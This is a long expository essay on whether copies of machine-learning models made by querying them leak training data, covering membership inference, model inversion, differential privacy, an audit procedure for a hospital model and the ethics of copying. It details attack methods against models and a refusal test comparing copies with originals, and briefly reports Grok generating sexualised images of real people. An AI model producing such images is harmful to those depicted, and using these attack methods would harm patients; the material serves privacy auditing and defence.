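For language models, *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) combines many weak signs that a model trained on particular texts. The method needs the suspect model's loss on each text, which a service that returns only text does not provide. It also needs comparison texts that the suspect's developer has never had, and these must be of exactly the same kind, which is difficult to achieve. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that small differences between sets of blog posts led to false accusations, and that a dishonest author could cause them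 deliberately. It proposes generating the comparison texts with a model. But *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that on small datasets the differences between real and generated text obscured the signal, and that in one set of tests only 12 of 32 verdicts were correct.

When dataset inference works on a copy made by querying, it shows not only that the model was copied but also that the copy contains some trace of the original's training data. The clinic never saw the hospital's records, so if its model still responds differently to them than to fresh records of the same kind, that trace must have come through the original's answers. Maini and colleagues argue that every stolen copy contains such a trace.

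Their own figures do not establish this. Their copies trained on labels showed a difference between the two groups of 1.0 with ten classes and 0.1 with 100. The innocent models that Szyller and colleagues trained showed larger differences, 1.1 and 0.3. The set-ups differ, so the comparison is rough, but similar data alone might explain the apparent trace. The hospital would need to show that a model trained on other patients from the same wards does not produce the same result. Even then, the result would be an average over many records, and the hospital would need a separate test to learn whether the copy reveals that any particular patient was among them.

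## Testing whether a copy exposes training records

The clinic never saw the hospital's records, so if its copy reveals that a particular woman was in the training data, that information most likely reached the copy through the 20,000 answers.

### How a record could reach the copy

The hospital's records train the original, the original produces answers, and the answers train the copy. Each step can lose information about the records, but no step can add any. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

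I(R; C) ≤ I(R; A) ≤ I(R; M).

R is the records, M the original model, A the queries and the model's answers, and C the copy. I(X; Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. The inequality holds as long as anything the copier adds, such as its own data, is independent of the records. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) applies this to membership inference and concludes that no attack on the copy can be more powerful than the best attack on the original.

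Suppose the hospital's model is a neural network that has memorised one unusual patient, a 34-year-old with eleven admissions who never came back. The network gives most patients like her a 60% chance of readmission, but it gives her 3%. If none of the clinic's queries describes anyone close to her, no answer reflects the 3%, and the copy will probably put her near 60% too. If one query does come close, the copy may partly reproduce her low prediction. By contrast, four answers are enough to copy the four-parameter formula completely, but the formula contains almost no information about any one patient.

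The inequality compares the best possible attacks by people with full access to what they are attacking, and real attackers fall short of that. A customer who gets only labels from the original sees a small part of what it contains, while someone who holds the copy can inspect every parameter. The information may also be easier to find in the copy. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues attacked some copies and the answers used to train them. The attack on the copies worked better, although a copy cannot contain more information than the answers did. They suggest that training the copy helps by filling in the gaps between answers.

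### Testing without limits or logs

An outsider who tests the original model directly has to send it queries about the people concerned. The hospital can cap those queries, refuse suspicious ones, round the answers and keep a log. It can't do any of this with a copy. The clinic could run ten thousand names through its copy overnight without the hospital knowing. If the hospital later found a leak and retrained its model, the copy would still leak.

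Tramèr and colleagues measured what a copier gains in this way, using a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Earlier researchers had shown that model inversion could reconstruct a recognisable face from such a model by searching for the image that the model gives the highest probability of being a particular person. Each class here is one person, so De Cristofaro's objection that inversion only reveals what a class has in common offers little reassurance. With query access alone, the search took about 20,600 queries per face, or around 800,000 for all 40.

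Tramèr and colleagues first extracted the model with 41,216 queries, then ran the search on their copy. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those produced with the original's parameters. Extraction used about a twentieth of the queries needed to attack all 40 people directly, but twice as many as an attack on one person, so it saved queries only when reconstructing more than two faces. Saving time required more faces, because solving for the parameters took ten hours and a direct attack took 24 minutes per face.

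An attacker who wants to know about one patient has little reason to copy a model first, but copying is worthwhile when there are many patients to check.

### Models with records inside them

In a few kinds of model, a copy exposes records without any further attack. Kernel logistic regression, one of these, scores an input by its similarity to certain training examples that the model keeps. For one class, the score is

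s(x) = b + Σᵣ aᵣ K(x, xᵣ),

where each xᵣ is a stored training example, aᵣ is its weight and K measures similarity. The stored examples are among the model's parameters, so anyone who recovers the parameters recovers the examples.

Suppose a model has one input, the length of a hospital stay, and stores one patient who stayed six days. Its score for a stay of x days is s(x) = −2 + 3e^(−(x−6)²). An attacker who asks about stays of 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 days gets scores of −1.95, −0.90, 1, −0.90 and −1.95, which peak at the stored patient's length of stay.

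Tramèr and colleagues did this with small pictures of handwritten digits. Their first model stored 20 training pictures of 64 pixels each. Together with the weights and constants, these pixels made 1,490 unknowns. Each query returned ten probabilities, so 5,000 queries gave 50,000 equations. The solution contained pictures that closely resembled the stored ones. A second model stored all 1,257 of its training pictures, and the attackers searched for only ten. They recovered something like the average picture of each digit, which reveals much less about any single picture.

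None of the prediction services examined offered this type of model at the time. But support vector machines, which also keep training points, were common, so an assessor should find out the model's type before planning any experiment.

### Overfitting pulls the two risks apart

Most models don't store records outright. In these models, overfitting helps membership inference but hinders extraction, as Rigaki and Garcia reported. In *ML-DOCTOR*, Liu, Wen and colleagues (2022) trained 20 image classifiers, using five network designs on each of four data sets, and ran both membership inference and model stealing attacks on each classifier. The two attacks' success rates were negatively correlated (r = −0.821), so models that revealed more about who was in their training data tended to yield worse copies.

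Two of the classifiers show the pattern. They had the same design, ResNet18, but one learned to recognise grey pictures of clothing and the other a varied set of colour photographs:

| | Clothing | Varied photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training images | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new images | 90.9% | 52.4% |
| Copy's agreement with the original | 92.7% | 52.4% |

The photograph classifier labeled every training image correctly but got nearly half of the new ones wrong. It was much more confident about images it had trained on, so an attacker with access to its parameters could tell training images from new ones 91% of the time. The classifier was also much harder to copy, because many of its answers depended on training images that the copier didn't have.

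The twenty models came from four data sets, so they aren't independent observations, and much of the correlation could reflect differences between the data sets. But Liu, Wen and colleagues also followed individual models through training. Between 10 and 100 passes through the data, membership inference became more effective and model stealing less effective. Because each model's design and data stayed the same, this is better evidence that overfitting drives both effects.

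They ran both attacks on the originals and did not test the copies for membership. Their result predicts which originals are likely to leak and which are likely to be easy to copy. It does not show what happens when somebody uses enough queries to copy a leaky model well.

### Membership inference through a copy built from labels

In *LoMime*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) used queries to attack networks that returned only labels. They deliberately overfitted the networks, which classified nearly all their training records correctly but only 54% to 66% of new ones. They trained one network on 10,000 records from Texas hospitals.

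The attacker starts with a small set of records, about a tenth the size of the training set, randomly changes some of their features to make new queries, and uses active learning to choose among them. Once the copy is ready, the attacker works offline, measuring how much a chosen person's record has to change before the copy's label flips and comparing that distance with a threshold.

The table gives the membership attack's AUC, which here is the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member.

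| Training data | Queries | Copy's fidelity | AUC on the copy | AUC on the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 1,000 | 47.4% | 0.590 | 0.892 |
| Locations | 10,000 | 76.9% | 0.836 | 0.892 |
| Locations | 100,000 | 91.3% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Purchases | 1,000,000 | 96.2% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Texas hospitals | 10,000 | 54.8% | 0.521 | 0.842 |
| Texas hospitals | 100,000 | 78.0% | 0.716 | 0.842 |
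| Texas hospitals | 1,000,000 | 88.6% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

A good enough copy of a leaky model leaks almost as much as the original. The copy's slightly higher figure for locations does not contradict the data processing inequality, which limits only the best possible attack, and this attack was imperfect. A poor copy leaks little, and when the copy was made with 10,000 queries to the hospital network, the membership attack was barely better than guessing. The clinic's 20,000 queries are closer to the low end of the range, although the number needed depends on the model, and the Texas records had 6,170 features each.

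Earlier label-only attacks queried the original model directly and needed about 10,000 queries per person, so a million queries would test 100 people. Oksuz and colleagues used a million queries to copy the model and could then test any number of people on the copy.

Even the best copy of the Texas network was clearly worse than the original at revealing training records when the attacker allowed few false positives. This matters to patients because someone who wants to claim that a named person was in a hospital's data needs a low false-positive rate. A high AUC can come mostly from ranking the easy half of the cases roughly correctly.

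An attacker may not even need a small set of real records. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, used image and language generators to produce the inputs for extraction, membership inference and inversion, and reported results comparable to those of attackers who had the training data. These inputs may not be independent of the records, though. If a generator was trained on photographs from the web, some of them may show people who are also in the records.

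### When the copier already has the records

The data processing inequality assumes that the copier's own data are independent of the training records. The clinic might unintentionally break this assumption, since some of its patients have probably been treated at the hospital. If it queries the hospital's model with one of these patients' details, it trains its copy on the same answer that a direct membership attack would use.

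In an experiment called *MExMI*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2022) show how far a copier can take this. The attacker had a pool of 150,000 images, of which 50,000 were the original's actual training images, but did not know which ones. The attack went round in a loop:

1. Send a batch of images to the original and train a copy on the answers.
2. Use membership inference on the copy to guess which images in the pool were training images.
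3. Choose the next batch from those, and give likely members five times the weight in training.

At the end, the attack also trained the copy on the remaining suspected members. After 16,000 queries, the copy's predictions matched the original's on 94.07% of test images, compared with 82.93% for the same extraction attack without membership inference. Up to 84% of the images flagged as members were members, compared with a third if images had been picked at random. Improving the copy made the membership guesses more accurate, which in turn improved the copy further.

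This seems to conflict with the negative correlation in *ML-DOCTOR*, but the two experiments measured different things. Liu, Wen and colleagues compared models and found that those that leak more about their training data are harder to copy. Xiao and colleagues studied one model at a time and found that each attack can help the other when the copier already holds the model's training records, mixed in with other records.

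The attack probably identifies training records less well than the membership result suggests. The 50,000 members came from one image collection and the 100,000 non-members from another, so the attack could succeed in part by telling the collections apart. When the pool contained no training images, fidelity rose only from 76.30% to 79.11%. In a separate trial where all the candidate images came from a single collection, fidelity was 92.30% with a pool made up entirely of training images and 90.32% with a pool containing none. Having the same kind of data as the training set seems to help a copier more than having the training records themselves.

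Overlap also creates a risk unrelated to the hospital's training, because the copy can memorise the records that the clinic used as queries. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues found that training on another model's answers does little to hide the queries. Even an attacker who could only train stand-ins for the original model identified up to 1% of the queries at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate expected by chance. So if a test on the clinic's copy flags a patient whom both institutions have treated, the copy may have memorised the clinic's own file on her.

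### Traces in answers about other people

Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested whether a model's answers still reveal anything about individuals once overlapping records are removed. They removed 5,275 near-duplicates from a standard image collection, trained original models on one part of it, and trained copies on the originals' answers about another part.

The attack estimates whether a given record was in the original model's training data. The attacker trains many originals of their own, half with the record and half without, and makes a copy of each. Suppose that, for one patient, copies give her record an average score of −0.4 if their originals were trained on it and −1.0 if they were not. In both groups, the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. A score of −0.5 from the suspect copy is then about 20 times as likely if its original was trained on her record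 as if it was not. The attack uses this ratio as evidence of membership in the training data.

Copying protected the records on average, but many were almost as exposed through the copy as through the original. For one in twenty of the images, the attack's success rate fell by less than 8 percentage points. For the same share of a set of shopping records, it fell by less than 5 points, and for Texas hospital records, by less than 4. The records most exposed in the original also tended to be the most exposed in the copy.

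One of the exposed images was a red parrot. The copier never queried the original model about it, but the model's answers about ten other images revealed, with 73% accuracy, whether the parrot had been in the training set. Only two of the ten images showed birds. Most of the others showed different subjects in similar shades of red, and training on the parrot made the original slightly more likely to classify them as birds. Similarly, a patient with a rare combination of illnesses might shift a hospital's predictions for other people who have one of those illnesses.

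When the researchers put the near-duplicates back, the leak grew for the images that had them. An attacker who could plant mislabelled examples in the original model's training data could also make other people's records easier to detect in both the model and its answers.

These attackers had data of the same kind as the training set, knew which inputs the copier had used, and trained up to thousands of models for comparison. They also worked with full lists of probabilities, which carry more of these faint traces than labels do. The method is therefore more useful for an audit than for an attack, because the hospital has all of these advantages and an insurer who came across the clinic's copy would have few of them.

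### Memorised text in copied language models

A language model can leak more obviously, by repeating a passage from its training data. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a large original model on a million passages from the web, then trained small models on the same passages in different ways. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model produced the next 50 exactly.

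| Model | Parameters | Passages memorised |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 billion | 0.33% |
| Small model trained directly on the passages | 1.4 billion | 0.17% |
| Copy trained on the original's probabilities | 1.4 billion | 0.07% |
| Copy trained on the original's text | 1.4 billion | 0.07% |

In another family of models, the original memorised 8.9% of the passages and the copy only 0.09%. Most of what the copies memorised was highly predictable text that the directly trained small model had memorised too. To see what came from the original alone, Borkar and colleagues looked at the 1,955 passages that the original had memorised and the directly trained model had not. The copy trained on probabilities had also memorised 18 of these, and the copy trained on text had memorised 50.

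The higher figure is the relevant one because a customer copying a commercial model would train on the text it produces. But the researchers got that text by prompting the original with the opening of every training passage, which few outsiders could do. A copier who asks for programming help is much less likely to get the original to reproduce a memorised medical record.

By contrast, Dankers and Raunak (2025), in *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, found that copies memorised more than directly trained models of the same size. The copies learned from an original model's translations of the sentences it had trained on. They reproduced 3.4% more of the original training translations word for word than the directly trained models did. They also had a 57% higher rate of a more extreme kind of memorisation, in which a model gives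 the full translation after seeing no more than three quarters of the sentence.

The two studies differ on whether copying is safer than training directly on the records, but they agree that a copy memorises less than its original, as expected from the data processing inequality. The comparison with direct training does not matter to the hospital's patients, because the clinic never had their records to train on. They need to know whether any information about their records reached the copy, and both studies found that some information about the original's training records did.

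In both of those studies, the copier also used the original's training inputs. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) instead split 11,000 written instructions and responses into two halves. They trained originals on one half and used the other to train copies by six methods. The best membership attack on the copies reached an AUC between 0.64 and 0.83, depending on the copying method. Smaller copies leaked less but were also less capable.

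The results look less alarming at low false-positive rates. At a 5% false-positive rate, the attacks identified an average of about 7% of members for copies from one model family and about 8% for another. Copies trained on the original's exact text were among the most vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the original sometimes answered with sentences from its private half, which the copy then trained on directly. They also report that for 11.35% of the samples, a copy reproduced as many tokens of the private text as the original did. That figure probably overstates what the copies inherited, because it includes any text predictable enough for an unrelated model to complete in the same way.

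*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared twelve published language models with their distilled versions. Membership attacks were about equally accurate on both overall, but they correctly identified actual members more often in the distilled versions. This is weak evidence about theft because the non-members came from data released after the models, so an attack could partly rely on the age of the text. The study also counts the original model's training data as the distilled model's own.

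### What differential privacy guarantees

Experiments show that particular attacks succeed or fail. Differential privacy limits all of them at once, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. A training procedure T, which must involve some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

for every two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and every set S of possible results. A small ε means that adding or removing one record hardly changes the chance of any result. The δ is a small allowance for cases where that limit fails.

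The guarantee also covers anything made from the result without going back to the records, a property called post-processing. Suppose the clinic turns the hospital's model into a copy by some procedure f. The copy falls into a set S′ exactly when the model falls into the set of models that f turns into members of S′. The inequality already holds for that set of models, so it holds for the copy with the same ε and δ. This is true however many queries the clinic sends, and even if it later gives the copy to a cleverer attacker.

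To see what this means for membership inference, let S be all the results that would lead an attacker to say "she was in the data". The probability of S when her record was in the data is the true-positive rate, and the probability when it was not is the false-positive rate. The definition then becomes

true positives ≤ e^ε × false positives + δ.

With ε = 1, δ close to zero and 1% false positives, the attacker can identify at most 2.718 × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the people who were in the data. The limit loosens quickly as ε grows:

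| ε | Most members an attacker can identify at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4.6 or more | no limit |

Even with the guarantee at ε = 1, some of an attack's accusations can be informative. If half the people on an attacker's list were in the data, up to 73% of those the attack flagged could be real members (2.7 out of every 3.7), though it would flag very few people.

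Hospitals have to be careful about whether the guarantee covers a discharge or a patient. A readmission model trains on discharge records, so a patient with three admissions contributes three. If the guarantee protects a single discharge with ε = 1, the protection for that patient is only ε = 3, and the limit rises from 2.7% to about 20%. Patients who return most often would have the weakest protection unless the hospital sets the guarantee per patient.

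None of this stops anyone from copying the model, because a copier doesn't need any single record. If private training changes the 0.4 in the hospital's formula to 0.41, four queries will still recover the whole formula, including the 0.41, and the clinic's predictions will be as good as the hospital's.

Oksuz and colleagues trained their location model with DP-SGD, a method that limits how far each record can move the parameters and adds random noise. At ε = 20, the AUC of membership inference fell from 0.892 to 0.764 on the original and from 0.896 to 0.735 on the copy. The copy still agreed with the protected original on 85% of inputs and was just as accurate. The formal limit at ε = 20 rules out nothing, since e^20 is about 485 million, so the results show only that this attack became less successful. Liu, Wen and colleagues also found that DP-SGD generally reduced membership inference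 but was not effective against model stealing.

The guarantee covers only what the hospital did with a patient's record. If the clinic trains its copy on its own file about her, the copy may expose that file. The guarantee also does not stop anyone from working out her earlier admissions from a leaked score.

### A test for the hospital's model

The hospital can find out what the clinic's copy reveals by repeating the copying under controlled conditions. It has the records, the training program and, if it kept logs, all 20,000 queries. Repeating the process is quick when the models are small. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues trained each of their networks for hospital and shopping records in under a minute.

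1. Obtain the copy itself, and run the test at the hospital or with a neutral expert. Sending patients' details to the clinic's interface would disclose them to the clinic, the same drawback that dataset inference has.
2. Choose 1,000 patients whose records trained the original and 1,000 similar patients, from the same wards and years, whose records did not. Include patients with rare histories. Test separately anyone whom the clinic has also treated.
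3. Train 100 reference originals, each with a random half of these 2,000 patients added to the rest of the training data. Each patient will be in about 50 of them.
4. Copy each reference original with the clinic's logged queries, using the same kind of model as the clinic's and the same form of answer that the clinic received.
5. For each patient, compare the reference copies made with and without her record, and calculate which group the clinic's copy resembles more. Use the reference copies to set a threshold that flags 1% of the patients whose records were left out.
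6. Apply that threshold to the clinic's copy. Then run the equivalent test on the original, through its ordinary interface.

By chance, the test should flag about 10 of the 1,000 patients who were not in the training data, and usually between 4 and 16. If it flags a similar number of those who were, this attack has found no leak. If it flags 60, the copy reveals membership for some of them. The comparison with the original helps to explain the result:

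| Members flagged in the original | Members flagged in the copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| About 10 | About 10 | Neither leaks to this attack |
| 80 | About 10 | The original leaks, but the clinic's queries did not carry the leak across |
| 80 | 60 | The copy leaks too, and its holder can test people offline |
| About 10 | 60 | The interface hides a leak that is easier to find in the copy, or the clinic's own data overlap with the hospital's |

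A few people can be badly exposed even when the totals look safe. The assessor can find them by testing each of the 100 reference copies against the other 99 and counting how often the method correctly guesses whether each patient's record was in the training data. For a patient whose record leaves no trace in the copies, it will be right about 50 times. If it is right 95 times for a woman with a rare disease, the copying process exposes her, even if the other 999 patients are safe.

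The test will very probably find nothing in the four-parameter formula, but the outcome is much less certain for a large neural network trained on few patients. A negative result covers only the attack the assessor ran, so it is weaker than a differential privacy guarantee with a small ε. If the result is positive, the assessor should report the attack, the false-positive rate and the number of patients, because a lawyer deciding whether the copy is personal data will need all three.

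If the hospital's service returned text, the hospital can first do a quicker check by searching its logged answers for passages from patients' records. Any passage it finds has already reached the clinic, whether or not the copy reproduces it. The assessor can then give the copy the first 50 tokens of each training record, see whether it continues the record correctly, and repeat the test on a model that never learned from the hospital's answers. Text that only the copy can complete probably came from the hospital.

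## Whether copying harms people when no record leaks

Suppose the test flags no more of the hospital's patients than chance would, and nobody can get a record out of the clinic's copy. The clinic still has a working model that exists only because those patients fell ill and the hospital kept notes. Some of the patients may object, and so may people later scored with the copy.

Contributors, the people whose records trained the original model, have different complaints from targets, the people about whom somebody uses a model to make predictions. A woman the hospital treated in 2019 is a contributor. If an insurer runs her details through the clinic's copy, she also becomes a target. So does any other applicant whose details the insurer runs through it, even one who has never been to the hospital.

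### Losing control of the model

EU data protection law lets people ask an organisation to erase their data, object to some uses of it, and hold the organisation to the purposes it gave when it collected the data. How far these rights apply to a trained model is disputed, but a patient whose record was used to train a hospital's model can at least write to the hospital, which she can't do with the holder of a copy she has never heard of. If the hospital erases her record and retrains its model, the copy doesn't change.

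Veale and colleagues give the best reply to this, which is that removing one person's data usually has little effect on what a model has learned. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's patients had heart failure and 230 of them were readmitted, so the model gives such patients a 23% chance of readmission. If one of the 230 has her record erased, the rate becomes 229 out of 999, or 22.9%, so a copy that still predicts 23% does her almost no harm.

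Veale and colleagues also point out that erasure has more effect when people ask for it together. If 100 of the 230 withdrew, the rate would fall from 23% to 14.4% (130 out of 900), and the hospital would have a reason to negotiate with them. A copy in circulation weakens their position because others can still get the old rate from it.

Erasing one person's record can also matter in a very small group. If the hospital has seen five patients with a rare disease and three came back, erasing one of the three moves the rate from 60% to 50%. But a membership test has a good chance of detecting a record with that much influence. If the test finds no trace of a patient in the copy, erasing her record would probably have changed little.

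Veale and colleagues conclude that if each contributor could object to any use of a model, a single person might be able to veto every use, which they call "highly problematic, and probably disproportionate". A patient who cannot stop the use of a copy of the clinic's model has therefore lost a power that she probably should not have had over the original.

The argument about purpose is harder to answer by counting patients. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) imagine a university hospital whose psychiatric patients volunteer their medical records and recordings of their speech for research. The researchers train a model that detects depression and anxiety from a person's voice, and they anonymise everything properly. An insurance company then obtains the model and uses it on people who phone the company.

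Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that this breaches the volunteers' trust even though none of their data has leaked. They propose that organisations train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. They also observe that neither contributors nor targets can follow a model through a chain of reuse. If someone extracts a copy, even the hospital may not know that its model is being reused.

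But in their scenario the hospital hands the model over, whereas in the running example the clinic takes it. The hospital in the example has kept its word to its patients, unless it was careless with the interface. The clinic uses its copy to predict readmissions, which is what the hospital built the model for. Under the proposed rule, a hospital that sold its model to an insurer would wrong its patients more than a clinic would by copying the model without permission and using it to plan care.

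Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier also worry that people will stop volunteering for research if models end up in places nobody agreed to. That could happen no matter who was to blame, but they offer no figures to support the prediction.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies delete models without showing that the models leak anything. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, traces the practice to the FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which covered "any algorithms or equations" that originated "in whole or in part" from the data the company had collected. Later orders use similar wording.

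| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the order required |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | Collected Facebook users' data under false pretences to target advertisements | Delete the data and the models |
| Everalbum (2021) | Misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of those who had left | Delete the data and the models |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers (2022) | Gathered children's data through a weight-loss app | Delete the data and the models |
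| Ring (2023) | Mishandled customers' video recordings | Delete the recordings, and the models unless technically infeasible |
| Amazon (2023) | Kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices | Keep the models, but don't train on recordings due for deletion |
| Rite Aid (2024) | Used biased face recognition that misidentified customers as criminals | Delete the images and the models |

Wilf-Townsend gives two main reasons for such orders. After the data is deleted, a model can still reveal some of it or be used to infer things about people, including people who were never in the data. A company that keeps the model also keeps much of what it gained by breaking the law. This second reason would apply even to a model that harmed nobody.

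Wilf-Townsend objects that the orders follow a "no bad bytes" rule. If a company trained a model on a million photographs and obtained one of them unlawfully, the usual wording would require it to delete the whole model, even though that photograph contributed almost nothing. Erasing one patient's record does little for the same reason. He proposes that courts weigh how culpable the company was, how much deletion would burden each side and the public, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough. When he wrote, no court had ruled on the matter.

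The FTC may be growing less willing to issue these orders. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", though he did not rule out any option, according to Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies*.

He was speaking on the day the agency settled with the dating site OkCupid, which in 2014 had given its users' photos to Clarifai, a company that makes face-recognition models. Clarifai then deleted three million photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified the deletion on 7 April 2026 and was not accused of wrongdoing.

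That was about twelve years after the photos changed hands. There is no sign that anyone extracted one of Clarifai's models in that time, but if a customer had, the copy would have survived. It might well fit the FTC's usual phrase, since it would originate in part from the photos, but somebody would still have to find it and get an order against whoever held it.

So when a company trained a model unlawfully, a copy of the model can survive the remedy, and the people in the data have a real grievance even if no photo leaks. The orders don't support the same conclusion about a model that the hospital trained lawfully with its patients' agreement, because there is no earlier wrong against the patients to remedy.

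### New inferences about people and groups

An insurer that holds the depression model can apply it to everyone who calls. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 applicants, 100 have depression. The model correctly flags 80 of them and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. If the insurer charges more to everyone flagged, 260 people pay extra, and 180 of them don't have depression. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) discusses predictions of sensitive traits in general and treats both correct and wrong ones as harmful, because a correct prediction exposes something private and a wrong one can lead to the same discrimination.

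None of the 1,000 needs to have contributed a recording. In *Predictive Privacy*, Mühlhoff (2022) treats this as a problem of collective data protection, because the anonymous data of many people makes it possible to predict things about someone else. Supporters of group privacy go further and hold that groups themselves have rights over how others define them. Veale and colleagues give the example of people with a rare condition who let a modeller study their smartphone data, which may make it possible to detect the condition in others who would rather keep it private. Mühlhoff said in an interview with heise online, *AI models*, that such volunteers unknowingly decide for the entire community, which makes individual consent the wrong instrument.

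*Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016), which introduced the hospital-discharge experiments on membership inference, offers the best reply. It argues that the correlations behind such inferences hold for the whole population, however the modeller chose the sample. The model would still detect depression in strangers if any one volunteer were left out of its training data. The maker of a model that works on new people cannot prevent such inferences.

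The Dalenius desideratum, an old standard, holds that a model should reveal no more about the person it is applied to than was known without it. De Cristofaro notes that no useful model can meet this standard. A readmission model, for example, is useful only if it gives the ward new information about a patient. If every new inference breached privacy, every use of a useful diagnostic model would be a privacy breach.

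This refutes a single contributor's complaint that the inference came from her record, but it does much less to address possible harm to applicants. Even if a pattern exists in the population, an insurer can't turn a phone call into a depression score without a model trained on patients' data. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier therefore treat possession of such a model as a form of power over people, even before anyone uses it. They add that consent offers applicants little protection when the insurer can turn away those who refuse.

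How much power a copy adds depends on what other models its holder could get. If the insurer can license a similar model or train one on its own claims records, copying the hospital's model hardly leaves applicants worse off. But if only the hospital had enough recordings to build one, the copy gives the insurer power over applicants that it couldn't otherwise get.

Another way to locate the harm is contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about her low mood expects a nurse to hear of it, but not an insurer. In the copying case, the volunteers' recordings never leave the hospital, but the insurer uses the model to turn the applicant's voice into a health assessment when she called only to ask about a policy. On this view, the insurer breaks the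 norms of that call and wrongs the applicant. A clinic that uses a copied model to plan its own patients' care breaks no such norm, even if it has treated the hospital badly.

### Safeguards that a copy may lack

Some protections are part of a model's behaviour, such as a chatbot's refusal to help someone track down a former partner. The evidence on whether copies keep such refusals is mixed. Other protections are run by the model's owner, who can check who a customer is, keep logs, and close the account of anyone who asks for the addresses of private individuals. These controls are not part of the model's answers, so a copy trained on those answers does not include them, and whoever runs the copy would have to build them again.

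Anthropic warns that governments could use models distilled from American ones for mass surveillance, and that the danger would multiply if the copies became freely available. It describes no case of a copy harming a particular person, and it has a commercial interest in stopping copiers. But this use of copied models is plausible, and it would harm people who have no connection to the training data.

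One can reply that the harm comes from using the model. An unused copy has exposed nobody, and a person who uses it to stalk someone is to blame. Original models can also lack the safeguards that the argument assumes they have. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes how, in January 2026, users discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok could itself, without being copied, turn ordinary photos of real people into sexualised images without those people's consent.

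The reply separates the copying from the injury but doesn't excuse the copier. Someone who takes the lock off a medicine cabinet, knowing that children use the room, shares some responsibility if a child is poisoned. Likewise, a copier who knows that a model's controls protect people and passes on a version without those controls shares some responsibility for any resulting harm.

An assessor can measure how much protection has gone by sending the same 200 harmful requests to the original, the copy and a freely available model of similar ability. If the original refuses 190, the copy 60 and the free model 150, the copy has put something new within reach of people who would misuse it. If the free model refuses only 50, they had no need of the copy. (The assessor should also check that the answers are any use, since a model can comply and get everything wrong.)

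### Models of one person

The reply about population patterns fails when a model is built to imitate one person. Suppose a company trains a model on twenty hours of an actor's recorded speech so that it can read any text aloud in her voice. Someone then copies the model by sending it a few thousand sentences and training a new model on the resulting audio. The copy can produce audio of her voice saying things she never said, even if nobody can recover a minute of the original recordings.

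The model of her voice could not exist without her recordings, whereas removing one heart patient's record changed the hospital's prediction by a tenth of a percentage point. The copier also took information about her as well as a function, because every answer contains the sound of her voice.

Other models are partly about individuals. Veale and colleagues mention automated lip-reading, which needs footage of a particular speaker to work well and then transcribes that person far more accurately than others. A copy of such a model might let a stranger read that speaker's words from silent video. Tramèr and co-authors extracted a face-recognition model of 40 people, and their copy could have picked those people out of new photographs even if they had not reconstructed any faces.

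Someone may be able to imitate the actor without touching the company's model. If she has narrated audiobooks, a copier can train on those, and the extraction adds little. This is less likely to apply to a private person, such as a patient who recorded her voice before an illness took it away. Fraud committed with the copy is again a harm from use, but even before any fraud, the copy has taken away the speaker's choice of who can speak as her.

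Copying a one-person model therefore wrongs that person, unless she has agreed to let anyone use her voice. The company may also have a claim for lost sales, but hers is separate, and she might object to the copy even if the company forgave the copier.

### If the owner had sold the model

All these arguments face the same objection. If the hospital could have lawfully licensed its model to the clinic with the same effect on patients, it seems odd to say that only the theft harmed them.

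Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would answer that some sales harm people too. Their main example of what the law should forbid is selling the depression model to an insurer. For them, the comparison with sales doesn't excuse copying, because either one can lead to a model being used for a purpose that contributors didn't agree to.

A sale also differs from copying in practice. It has a named buyer whom a regulator can find, and the licence may limit what that buyer does. The buyer also gets the model the hospital tested, whereas a poor copy makes errors about people that the original would not have made. These differences disappear if the hospital sells to anyone without conditions, or if the copy is as good as the original and its holder accepts the same limits. A fair comparison is therefore between copying and the sale the owner would actually have made.

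### Copying a model to inspect it

Calling every extraction a privacy attack can also harm the people a model affects. A lender whose scoring model unfairly rejects people from some groups has a reason to keep outsiders from studying it. The lender can say it is protecting privacy, which sounds better than protecting a trade secret, even if no borrower's record is at risk.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, examine how an outsider can check such a model through its answers. They define its unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in its average decision:

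μ = max over groups i and j of (E[h(X) | X in group i] − E[h(X) | X in group j]),

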